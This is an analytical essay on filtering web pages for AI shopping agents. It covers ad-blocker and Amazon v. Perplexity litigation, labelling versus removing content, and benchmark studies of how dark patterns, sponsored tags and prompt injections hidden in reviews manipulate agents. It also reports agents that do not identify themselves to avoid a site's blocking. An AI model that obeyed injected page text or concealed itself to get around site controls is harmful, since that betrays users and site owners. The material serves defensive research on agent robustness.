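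Eyeo's Adblock Plus stops the browser from requesting many advertisements. It can hide those that still load by changing the DOM and styling data that the browser builds from the page's code. Springer argued that its websites' code is a computer program, and that the DOM and styling data are forms of the same program. By this argument, altering them without permission is an unauthorised reworking, much as if Eyeo had edited the program and distributed the result.

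In 2023 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected Axel Springer's copyright claim against an ad blocker. It held that Springer, by putting its pages online for anyone to open, had consented to browsers copying them into memory. It also found that the blocker left Springer's files as they were and changed only how the program ran. A faulty entry in the blocker's list had once hidden articles on one of Springer's sites, but the court saw no relevant difference between hiding articles and hiding advertisements.

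Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned part of that ruling on 31 July 2025. Its judgment, *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), held that the Hamburg judges had failed to explain which code they were treating as protected, so nobody could tell whether the blocker interfered with it. The court did not hold that ad blockers infringe copyright. *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, adds that the Hamburg findings were contradictory, because the judges had said both that the blocker only influenced how the program ran and that it overwrote some of the program's commands. The judges had also ignored Springer's argument about bytecode, an intermediate form into which a browser translates a site's scripts before running them. The Federal Court thought that bytecode might be protected and that the blocker might interfere with it.

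The case went back to Hamburg, and no later ruling seems to have settled it. FSFE (2025), which campaigns for free software, describes this as a second opportunity for Springer to challenge ad blockers. Springer would still have to overcome several defences. According to the IPKat, a publisher who makes a site freely available may have consented to the copying involved in displaying it, even if a blocker alters the display. European law also has an exception for some temporary copies. In October 2024, in a case brought by Sony, the European Court of Justice ruled that protection covers the text of a program's code but not what the program does. This seems to favour Eyeo.

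eyeo argues in *German court decision* that no business should stop people from choosing their own browser settings. This is persuasive when the settings affect one person's screen. A reader of The IPKat's post pointed out that browsers, operating systems and displays all let people change how a page looks, so it would be odd if doing so infringed copyright. The point is even stronger for AI agents, because every agent needs software to convert the page into a form it can read. A broad ruling in Springer's favour might cover that conversion as well as the filtering.

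Agent Browser Shield edits pages inside the browser, much as Adblock Plus does, so a ruling against one could threaten the other. A filter that edits the text after the browser has extracted it might be safer from this argument, because it wouldn't alter running code. Springer would have the same reasons to object to either kind of filter, which suggests that copyright in computer programs is poorly suited to protecting advertising income, publishers' main concern.

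### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about whether an agent may enter a site at all. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity it did not want this. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to make the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently.

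Perplexity replied that easier shopping makes customers happier, but that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The same article mentions two of Amazon's own shopping tools, an assistant called Rufus and a feature that buys from other brands. Amazon therefore had a commercial reason to keep a rival out, whether or not its complaint about secrecy had merit.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant away from Amazon while the case continued. On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order.

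The Act penalises whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, sets out their reasoning. The browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The Act applies to persons, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, so it can't legally be the one accessing Amazon's computers. The user is therefore the one accessing them, with the tool's help.

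The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Amazon were right, its own customers might face prosecution for helping Perplexity access the site. As evidence of harm, Amazon had said that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found this weak and abstract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their concern that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

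The judges decided much less than the delegation principle, that an agent may use whatever access its user has, though their reasoning resembles it. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they did not address whether Perplexity had authorisation, because they had already found that it did not access anything. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. They also allowed that a company with more control over its agent might itself count as accessing the site, which could matter for agents that run on a vendor's servers rather than on the user's computer. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the judges were only assessing Amazon's chances on the evidence so far.

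For sites, the most useful part of the opinion may be a footnote in which the judges say that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the ruling as an improvement on bad precedent, but Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, highlights the footnote in comments appended to the article. The footnote lets sites use the delegation argument in their own favor, because if the agent has only the access its user has, the site can keep the agent out by restricting the user.

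Goldman worries that if sites enforced such terms strictly, people would have to check whether they had permission before visiting any site, and could get into serious legal trouble by accident. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and site owners need some power to keep out attackers. He expects site owners to claim more power than they need, whatever the law gives them.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against what agents might do in their systems (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). A software industry association supported Amazon, complaining that nobody can now tell when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). Everything-PR reports that the court refused a rehearing on 10 September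 and that the case returned to the district court.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law rather than hacking law. According to Constantin, the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

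Amazon generally holds that agents that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps should with restaurants. The demand for openness is reasonable, since an honest agent loses little by identifying itself, and Pattison and colleagues would also require it. The right to refuse is more doubtful when the business runs a competing agent. Refusing an agent may also exclude the person using it. A restaurant that refuses a delivery app can still serve customers directly, but a person who relies on her agent to shop, perhaps because she finds websites hard to use, may have no convenient way to use the site without it.

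### What neither case decides about filtering

The German courts have been considering people who look at a screen, and the American judges did not ask what Comet shows its model. Their reasoning would be the same if the Assistant's screenshots had every advertisement blacked out. Neither case settles whether a site may insist that an agent receive the whole page, or what a site can do if an agent enters into a contract after a filter has removed some of the terms.

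The footnote about terms of service suggests that a hotel could forbid its customers to send agents. That doesn't mean the hotel could admit agents on condition that they read the sponsored listing, or that a court would enforce such a condition. The hotel would also struggle to detect a breach, since a filter on the traveller's computer can hide the listing after the page arrives.

The site's best case is for setting conditions openly when an agent arrives. On the booking page, the hotel would want the injection removed, because a stranger put it there to rob a guest. It could fairly ask that the agent receive the full price and the cancellation terms, because the traveller needs to know them before they bind her. It has no good claim to keep the insurance box ticked, because she was always free to untick it and her filter only does that for her. Its claim is strongest for the sponsored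 listing, which helps pay for the page. If her agent won't look at the listing, the hotel may charge the agent or turn it away, but it shouldn't let the agent in and then hide the complaint about building work from it.

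## The case for labelling content instead of hiding it

Users, vendors and sites disagree about who should write a filter's rules, but whoever writes them can label content instead of deleting it. On the booking page, the filter would mark the €22 insurance as an extra the traveller had not requested and the €240 room as an advertisement, and let the agent decide what to do about both. A wrong label also does less damage than a wrong deletion, because the agent can still see the hotel and overrule the label.

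The case for labelling draws on John Stuart Mill's argument against silencing opinion and on the principle that anyone who interferes with others should use the least intrusive means that works.

### Mill's argument and the least intrusive means

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave four reasons for letting people express opinions that nearly everyone else rejects. The opinion may be true, and anyone who suppresses it assumes he cannot be mistaken. It may be false overall but contain part of the truth. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to defend the accepted view will hold that view as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. They may also forget what the accepted view means, and it will stop affecting how they live.

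The first two reasons concern mistakes by whoever hides the content, so they apply whether the reader is a person or a machine. Someone who writes a rule to remove all advertising assumes that no advertisement is worth reading, and on the booking page that mistake means the traveller misses a room that is €45 cheaper.

Mill's last two reasons depend on the reader being a person, because they concern what happens to people's minds and characters when nobody contradicts them. A booking agent that starts each task afresh has no long-held convictions that could weaken, and it doesn't need to feel strongly about its views on Lisbon hotels.

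Mill also assumed that readers can weigh what they read. He excluded children from his principle, along with anyone else he thought unable to learn from free discussion. His argument therefore supports labels for agents only if agents can discount content after a warning, which experiments can test. He made another exception for incitement. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A prompt injection is closer to the speech to the mob than to the newspaper article, because its author wants the agent to act and gives it nothing to consider.

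The principle of least intrusive means also appears in Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill thought that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child or in no state to think. Mill also accepted that the state could require warning labels on poisons, since no buyer could wish not to know about the danger. Pattison and colleagues' test for sites that block agents follows the same principle.

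The principle supports labelling content only when the label works. If an agent will obey an injection despite the warning beside it, the principle supports removing the injection.

### A precedent from 2002

Internet engineers debated similar questions long before AI agents existed. Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES) was a proposal for servers between a website and its visitors to scan pages for viruses, translate them or shrink them for slow connections. One engineer called the idea "deeply evil". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, warned that governments could use such servers to censor the web without readers knowing. *IAB Architectural and Policy Considerations for Open Pluggable Edge Services* (RFC 3238; Floyd and Daigle, 2002) lists nine points that the Internet Architecture Board wanted any standard for these services to address. *Open Pluggable Edge Services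 (OPES) Treatment of IAB Considerations* (IETF, 2004) describes how the design dealt with them. The points about consent, notification and access to the original are the most relevant to filters.

The consent condition requires either the reader or the site to explicitly authorise the service. Agent Browser Shield meets it if the traveller installed it herself. A filter that the agent's vendor runs secretly does not, because neither she nor the hotel authorised it. Floyd and Daigle thought one party's consent was necessary but not enough, since the other party might not know that anything had changed.

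Both the publisher and the reader should be able to find out what the service did. Floyd and Daigle imagine a reader who requests a paper on computer viruses by the security researcher Steve Bellovin and learns that her virus scanner has rejected it. The paper may contain a virus, the scanner may have mistaken a paper about viruses for a virus, or someone may have hacked the scanner to reject everything Bellovin writes. The reader can't easily tell which. Bellovin has the strongest reason to find out, and if he knew about the rejection, he could warn readers that some scanners reject his paper and let them decide whether to get it another way.

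A filter could make the same mistake on the booking page, for example by treating a guest's warning about a card scam as the scam itself. Under this requirement, the traveller should learn that the filter masked twelve reviews, whereas Agent Browser Shield tells agents not to report removed content as missing. The hotel should also be able to find out if it asks, and could then delete the one review that caused the masking. Floyd and Daigle admit that attackers could use such notices to refine their viruses, but they expect attackers to do that anyway.

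**Access to the original.** If the site offers an unmodified version, the service must not prevent the reader from getting it. Agent Browser Shield meets this requirement because the traveller can switch the filter off and open the hotel's page. But she has no reason to look unless she knows that something is missing, so this right is of little use without notification. The page may also have changed by the time she opens it. The agent's access depends on the filtering rule. It can reveal masked reviews with a click, but it cannot recover deleted HTML comments without reloading the page.

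RFC 3238 is a limited precedent. Floyd and Daigle were concerned with servers in the network and excluded programs on the reader's own computer, because readers know what they have installed and can compare the page before and after. Someone who has an agent read for them seldom makes that comparison, so the reason for the exemption hardly applies. The RFC also allows some hiding, such as a virus scanner blocking a file, if the reader chose the scanner, is told about the block and can bypass it. It therefore supports visible, reversible editing in general. Labelling is the simplest kind because it leaves the original on the page.

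### What Agent Browser Shield labels and what it removes

Agent Browser Shield labels some content and hides some. It marks likely add-ons in the basket and adds a warning to the sign-up pages of services that are hard to cancel, such as Amazon Prime and Adobe. The warning grades the difficulty from "hard" to "impossible" and, where possible, links to the cancellation page. PixieBrix takes many of these grades from a volunteer directory and credits the directory in the warning, so that the agent can cite it to the user. The agent can still sign up if the user wants it to. But the extension removes advertisements and masks reviews, although it could have labelled those too.

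One possible justification for masking reviews is that they are more likely to contain a prompt injection, since strangers write them, while the site writes the basket. This is a good reason to treat reviews more cautiously, but a weaker reason to mask all of them. A separate rule already hides passages that match known injections, so masking adds protection only against the attacks that this rule misses.

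Hiding a basket item doesn't cancel it. If the filter hid the insurance line, the agent would buy the insurance without seeing it, which is worse than doing nothing. Hiding an advertisement leaves the order unchanged. This explains why the extension must not hide basket items, but not why it should hide advertisements.

PixieBrix seems to drop ads to save tokens, since it lists the rule under that goal. That may justify dropping a banner for running shoes, but a hotel listing takes few tokens and is relevant to the task. A better reason would be that attackers can buy advertising space, but PixieBrix doesn't give it. If the reason is saving tokens, the sponsored room should be labelled and kept on the page, like the insurance.

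### Jurors told to disregard evidence

The main objection to labels is that a reader may be unable to discount what it has already seen. The best-studied example is a judge telling jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence they have already heard. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favoured, and the judge's instruction did not eliminate the effect.

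Instructions to ignore information can even backfire. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes research from the 1950s in which mock jurors learned that a defendant was insured. Jurors whom the judge told to ignore this awarded more money than jurors who heard it without objection. Psychologists offer two main explanations. People under mental strain tend to think more about what they are trying to suppress, and people who feel restricted try to reassert their freedom.

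Some jurors don't take in the instruction at all. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory or decisions, and when asked, a quarter of the jurors did not remember receiving it.

The wording matters, though. Sandberg and colleagues cite experiments in which jurors heard a wiretap recording and were then told to ignore it. The jurors returned fewer guilty verdicts when told the recording was unreliable than when told the police had obtained it illegally. In other experiments, a lawyer questioned the motives of whoever had introduced the evidence, and the conviction rate fell to about that of jurors who had never heard it. Sandberg and colleagues combined both methods, and also asked mock jurors to commit in advance to disregarding such evidence and to advise future jurors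 on how to do so. These jurors convicted significantly less often than those who received only the usual instruction.

A label on a web page is usually meant to make the agent give something less weight, not forget it. The closest legal parallel is New Jersey's jury instruction on eyewitnesses, which explains why memory is unreliable. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* reports that the instruction substantially reduced mock jurors' reliance on weak identifications. But it made them more sceptical of eyewitnesses without making them better at telling good identifications from bad ones. An agent could respond to an "advertisement" label in the same way, by giving less weight to good and bad offers alike.

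The juror studies don't show how a language model will behave. A model probably doesn't resent a judge's tone, and its difficulties with long inputs may be quite different from a tired juror's. But the studies suggest testing labels that give a reason or point to a motive, which seem more likely to work than a bare order to ignore something.

### How labels move shopping agents

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested labels directly. The researchers built a mock online shop that showed an AI agent eight products at a time. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and added tags at random, so any difference in how often agents chose tagged and untagged products came from the tags. Each of three models, all since superseded, made almost 4,000 choices. The percentages below are for a product that an agent would choose 10% of the time without a tag.

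| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chosen with an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that would cancel out "Overall Pick" | 92% | 65% | 138% |

The "Sponsored" tag made the agents less likely to choose an item, but they didn't reject everything that carried it. The study's price-sensitivity estimates imply that a price cut of about 8% to 14%, depending on the model, would offset the tag. The sponsored hotel in Lisbon is about 16% cheaper than the other one. If the hotels were otherwise alike and a booking agent weighed price and advertising as these shopping agents did, it would still favour the cheaper room, though only slightly in GPT-4.1's case. A label would therefore give the traveller a good chance of getting a saving that a filter would have hidden.

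The much larger effect of "Overall Pick", the shop's own endorsement, should worry supporters of labelling. The researchers assigned this tag at random too, so agents accepted large price differences for a badge that carried no information about the product. Whoever controls the labels can therefore steer agents without hiding anything. A filter vendor that marked a rival's hotels "often overpriced" might hurt the rival nearly as much as if it had deleted them. A label should state something that others can check, such as that a hotel paid for its position, and leave out the vendor's opinion of the hotel.

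The effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, who worked on the study, covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. It reports that sponsored tags still reduce selection and platform promotion still increases it.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had agents choose between two software tools from a directory where providers write their own descriptions. Sales language made agents much more likely to pick a tool. In an exploratory test of five models, a "Sponsored" label reduced how often four of them chose the tool with the sales-heavy description by 26 to 34 percentage points, but the reduction for DeepSeek-V3 was only 3 points. A general warning that some tools were commercial partners clearly changed the choices of only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. Similarly,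 the shopping study found that telling agents to ignore a product's position hardly helped. A label beside the item seems to work better than a general warning, probably because the agent doesn't have to work out which items the warning covers.

Even with the label, most models preferred the tool with the sales language. Wang recommends keeping sales text away from the agent while it chooses and showing it to people afterwards. Praise could lead the small model GPT-5.4-nano to a tool that couldn't do the job, such as one that could email only 3 people when the user needed to reach 120. With praise on the weaker tool, nano picked the capable one in 49% of trials when the limits appeared in ordinary prose. This rose to 75% when the directory listed the limits in separate fields, and to 88% when it also removed the sales text. These results are good evidence for removing empty praise, which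 contains no information. They don't support hiding the sponsored hotel, because the traveller needs to know its price and location.

Labels also miss advertising that nobody has marked as advertising. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) offered agents two matched products, one with an extra sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers", and raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. For each of six such sentences, agents chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase that cancelled this preference ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Agent Browser Shield leaves bestseller badges visible because PixieBrix thinks they convey real information about what people prefer. That is reasonable when a shop awards the badges based on sales figures, but a seller can also write a similar claim without sales figures to support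 it.

If agents rate labelled advertisements lower and praise that looks independent higher, sellers have a reason to move their money from advertisements to such praise. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) raises a similar concern. A filter could also label claims it can't verify, but this risks covering the page with labels.

An agent also has to receive the label. *When Bots Browse* tested what AI agents report from web pages and found that nine out of ten missed a sponsored paragraph that a person could see in the browser. A filter must therefore put its label in the form of the page that the agent reads.

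### Which content a label can handle

Labels suit content that does harm only if the agent gives it too much weight. An agent can compare a sponsored hotel with the others on price, location and rating, and if it misjudges the offer, the traveller pays somewhat more or gets a worse room. The same is true of basket extras and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It is less clear that labels suit pressure tactics such as countdowns, because warnings about dark patterns have often failed to protect agents.

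Labelling private data, such as a credit card number, doesn't keep it from the model, so the filter has to mask it.

Prompt injection is the clearest case for removal, because the text can take effect as soon as the agent reads it. Labels may help, but in tests by Khodayari and colleagues, smaller models still followed up to 1.1% of injections when the page's structure showed where the text came from. An agent that obeys 1% of injections may eventually give away its user's card number, which is worse than wasting a little of her money by misjudging 1% of advertisements. In this case, the least intrusive remedy that works is to remove the injection, tell the agent that something is gone and keep a copy for the traveller.

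The other eleven reviews are harder, because a filter can't always tell which one contains the attack. The agent could read them labelled as strangers' words, without being able to pay or visit other sites. It would regain those abilities in a fresh session that received only a short list of facts, such as the early-morning building work. An injection might still put a false fact on the list, but it could not use the agent to send a card number anywhere.

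## Can agents resist manipulation without a filter?

Hiding a countdown timer from an agent helps only if the timer would have misled it. If agents give in easily to dark patterns, a vendor has a good reason to filter out those patterns by default, and most travellers would probably want it to. A filter does little for the traveller when the agent can notice a pre-ticked box and untick it. A label may then be enough, and the site has a stronger objection to software that alters its pages. The case for removing prompt injections depends less on how well agents usually resist them, because even a rare success can do serious harm.

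### What DECEPTICON found

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave agents 700 tasks, each containing a dark pattern. AI models wrote the websites for 600 of the tasks, and the other 100 used saved copies of real pages. In a typical task, the agent had to buy a bouquet for under $30 from a shop that had already ticked premium shipping. The agent could always avoid the pattern and still finish the task. A pattern counted as successful if the agent did what the pattern's designer wanted, even if it also did what the user wanted.

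On the AI-written pages, dark patterns worked in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts by agents, depending on the agent, and in 31% of attempts by people. On the real pages, they worked in 55.0% to 71.4% of attempts by agents and 33.4% of attempts by people. Obstruction, such as a pop-up in the way or a price that is hard to find, worked on every agent at least 85% of the time. The six main agents ran on models that are no longer current, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

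Larger models were more susceptible to dark patterns, which worked about 40% of the time on the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL model and 74% on the largest. Longer reasoning also seemed to hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dark patterns worked on it about 38% of the time when its reasoning limit was 256 tokens and 71% when the limit was 16,384. In one task, a pop-up advertised "Air Fryer B" as a product to buy before it was gone forever. With the short limit, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another product. With the long limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might point to a worthwhile product and bought Air Fryer B. For OpenAI's o3, the rate stayed between 67% and 70% regardless of reasoning effort.

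Differences in task completion explain part of the trend with size. An agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy the insurance by mistake. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and in more than 40% of its attempts it neither finished the task nor triggered the dark pattern. The largest model completed 38.6%, which also left it more exposed to dark patterns.

### Clean pages and warnings

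Each AI-written page also had a control version without the dark pattern. Agents completed 98.7% to 100% of their tasks on the control versions, compared with 19.6% to 36.5% when the pattern was present. A perfect filter would produce the control version, because it would remove the pattern and keep everything the task needs. The difference, between 63 and 80 percentage points, is the most any filter could have raised the completion rate on these tasks.

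A real filter would have to find a dark pattern before it could remove it. When Cuvin and colleagues asked four models to look for dark patterns, each model correctly identified one at some point in 63% to 73% of tasks. A filter relying on any of these models would have left the pattern in place in more than a quarter of tasks.

Cuvin and colleagues also tried warning the agents. A general description of dark patterns, with examples, reduced the patterns' success by an average of 12 points. A specific warning, which named the kind of pattern on the page and explained how to avoid it, reduced it by 29 points. The specific warning assumed a detector that never made mistakes, but agents that received it still completed only 58.3% of tasks on average, and it recovered less than half of what a clean page would have.

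This is the best evidence against relying on labels for dark patterns, but the warnings were crude. The urgency warning told the agent to choose any other item. On the hotel page, an agent that followed this advice would reject a good room because it had a clock beside it. A label that gives only the facts available to the filter, such as "the site ticked this box, and the user did not ask for it", might do better, as labels beside sponsored products did in the shopping experiments.

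The page's format also mattered. Dark patterns worked on the model GLM-4.5V 65% of the time when it received a screenshot with numbered buttons. The rate fell to 45% when it received only the accessibility tree, although it also failed to finish more often. A vendor can thus make an agent less susceptible by choosing how to convert the page, without deciding which content is manipulative.

### Why SusBench gives a different answer

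Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about agents in *SusBench*. They used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live websites, including Amazon and Booking.com, and wrote 313 tasks that would expose users to them. Five agents avoided 62.4% to 68.3% of the patterns, and 29 human participants avoided 67.5%. The overall difference between people and agents was not statistically significant.

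GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 appear in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't explain the conflict. People gave in about a third of the time in both, so the tasks in one study weren't much harder for them either. The table shows how often dark patterns worked, overall and for three kinds that the studies have roughly in common.

| Dark patterns that worked | DECEPTICON, agents | DECEPTICON, people | SusBench, agents | SusBench, people |
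|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 60–79% | 31% | 32–38% | 33% |
| Extras added or ticked in advance | 50–86% | 55% | 63–87% | 56% |
| Claims about other customers | 60–94% | 18% | 6–7% | 9% |
| Unwanted steps presented as compulsory | 46–72% | 34% | 8–17% | 8% |

The studies all found that pre-ticked boxes work on both agents and people. Their findings differ most on claims about other customers, probably because the claims were used for different purposes. In the example that Guo and colleagues give, such a claim promotes an unrequested free trial, beside a button labelled "No, thanks". An agent with a shopping list can ignore that. In DECEPTICON, the claims often bear on the task itself. An agent told to buy the best air fryer has to decide what "best" means, and a product's popularity looks like evidence that it is the best.

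The two teams also built and selected their patterns differently. Cuvin and colleagues gave an AI model examples and a record of an agent's earlier attempt, then told it to write patterns that would push the user into failing the task. They ran this process only once, to avoid tailoring the patterns to one agent. People then reviewed 1,990 candidates and kept 600 that worked properly, could be avoided and did not repeat one another. Guo and colleagues wanted patterns that would pass for a shop's ordinary design, and 25 of the 29 participants thought the patterns came from the websites. The first method may well have produced harder traps for agents. But agents also did badly on DECEPTICON's 100 real pages, so artificial websites can't be the whole explanation.

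The averages also cover different mixes of dark patterns. SusBench has no category for obstruction, which was the most effective kind in DECEPTICON, and it includes buttons that only make one choice more prominent, which almost everyone avoided. Guo and colleagues also left out the 6% to 13% of tasks in which an agent never responded to the pattern. In both studies, every task contained a dark pattern, so neither overall rate measures how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary shopping.

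SusBench also shows how software that prepares a page for an agent can cause a mistake. Some agents received a screenshot with boxes drawn around the buttons. The boxes helped them find the tiny close button on a pop-up, but sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" above a fake button. Two of these three agents avoided disguised advertisements less than half the time, while agents with a plain screenshot avoided them 84% of the time. The agents' own software seems to have separated the site's label from the button.

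Having a person watch the agent may not solve the problem if people and agents make similar mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang and colleagues found that human supervision helped agents avoid more dark patterns, but supervising took mental effort and narrowed people's attention, so they could miss things elsewhere on the page.

### One sentence under a product

Much of a shop's design applies milder pressure than dark patterns do. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. An agent chose between two products in a mock shop, and the researchers' software added a sentence under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" The software sat between the shop and the agent, as a filter does, so the experiment also measured what a vendor could do with a filter that inserts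 text.

When the products had their ordinary prices and ratings, the added sentence made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the product. For agents, the results ranged from no reliable effect to an increase of 37 points. The increase was 13 points for GPT-5 and 8 for o3, so not every agent was easier to sway than a person. When the researchers made the prices and ratings equal, which they did not test with people, the effect rose to 53 points for GPT-5 and 62 for GPT-4o.

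An agent is not obviously wrong to follow a recommendation when two products are otherwise equal, since it has to choose somehow. The most effective sentence was a claim that Wirecutter, a product review site, had made the item its top pick, which many shoppers would want to know if it were true. But it is worrying that the agents relied so heavily on claims they had not checked.

When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust experts' recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When they told agents that the user valued experts highly, the agents followed the recommendations almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. A traveller can therefore get some of a filter's protection by adding one sentence to her instructions, but she has to word it carefully, because these agents treated a mild preference as a strict rule.

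In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents bought six groceries from a mock supermarket that offered two versions of each. In some runs, the shop had preselected one version. In others, the shop described one version as having the highest customer satisfaction. The shop promoted each version to half the agents, so agents would have chosen the promoted version 50% of the time if the nudges had no effect.

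| Share of choices that followed the nudge | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Product with "highest customer satisfaction" | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning weakened the effect of preselecting a product and slightly strengthened the effect of a claim about satisfaction. Halimeh and colleagues compare this with the psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, reflective one. Preselection relies on the shopper not thinking about it, while a claim about satisfaction gives the shopper something to think about. These results are averages, and the models differed widely. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product only 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

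The user in this experiment expressed no preference between the products, so an agent that kept the preselected milk did not fail her. The results show that a shop can steer an agent when the user doesn't mind which product she gets. Testing whether a shop can steer an agent away from what the user asked for requires a task in which her request makes one product the right choice.

### Tests with a right answer

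*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in nine mock marketplaces, each with exactly one product that best meets the user's request. Each marketplace has a neutral version and one with eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, biased search rankings, pre-ticked extras and fees that appear late. The products and their final prices are the same in both. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time with the sales techniques.

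The strongest of these agents, GPT-5.6-Sol with little reasoning, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. But on the 20 general shopping tasks, more reasoning raised its score against the sales techniques from 51.7% to 90.0%. GPT-5 with little reasoning scored 0% on the same tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 11.7%. So newer and larger models resisted better, which appears to be the opposite of what Cuvin and colleagues found.

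The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Li and colleagues counted correct purchases, so a weak agent that gave up got no credit for avoiding a trap. DECEPTICON's main figure is how often a dark pattern worked, and giving up early keeps that figure low. The largest Qwen model in DECEPTICON also completed more tasks than the smallest. The results on reasoning still partly conflict, but they come from different models and traps, and the newer models matter more for a decision about filters today.

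Even GPT-5.6-Sol could be steered by the order of search results. Li and colleagues gave it a catalogue of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. With high reasoning, it found the best product in 90% of attempts when the ranking was neutral, but in none of 50 attempts when the marketplace favoured other products. In those 50 attempts, it always bought something acceptable from the first page. In a smaller shop, moving one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top raised its purchases from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts. So although a "Sponsored" tag was earlier found to put agents off, the prominent position that comes with the tag can matter more.

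A page filter could remove that sponsored product, but it couldn't move the best one up from page 60 of the results or show a fee that the site reveals only at a later step. Li and colleagues improved the agent's procedure by having it establish what the user wanted before browsing and check its decision before paying. On the large catalogue, this raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 0% to 80%. The smaller GPT-5.6-Terra went from 11.7% to 66.7% on a set of ordinary tasks, while Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker model, reached only 4.2%. For a capable agent, this procedure is less intrusive than a filter because it leaves the site's content unchanged.

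*CAVEAT* can't show what an agent loses by ignoring advertisements, because its marketplaces never promoted the best product. On the Lisbon page, the sponsored room is the cheaper one. An agent trained to do well in those marketplaces might learn to distrust every sponsored offer and miss the cheaper room.

In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) had 17 models with downloadable weights make bookings and purchases for a simulated user, and tested a filter on two of them. The filter removed promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields, much as Agent Browser Shield's default rules do. An attempt succeeded only if the agent made the right purchase, followed the user's privacy and spending rules, and reported truthfully what it had done. Neither the filter nor a checklist of instructions raised the success rate by more than 9 percentage points.

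The filter helped little, partly because sponsored labels and countdowns hardly changed these agents' choices even without it. The most common failure was sending a personal detail that the user had asked to approve first, which happened in 22% of attempts. Removing the field from the form doesn't help if the service needs the detail, because the agent's mistake is not asking the user.

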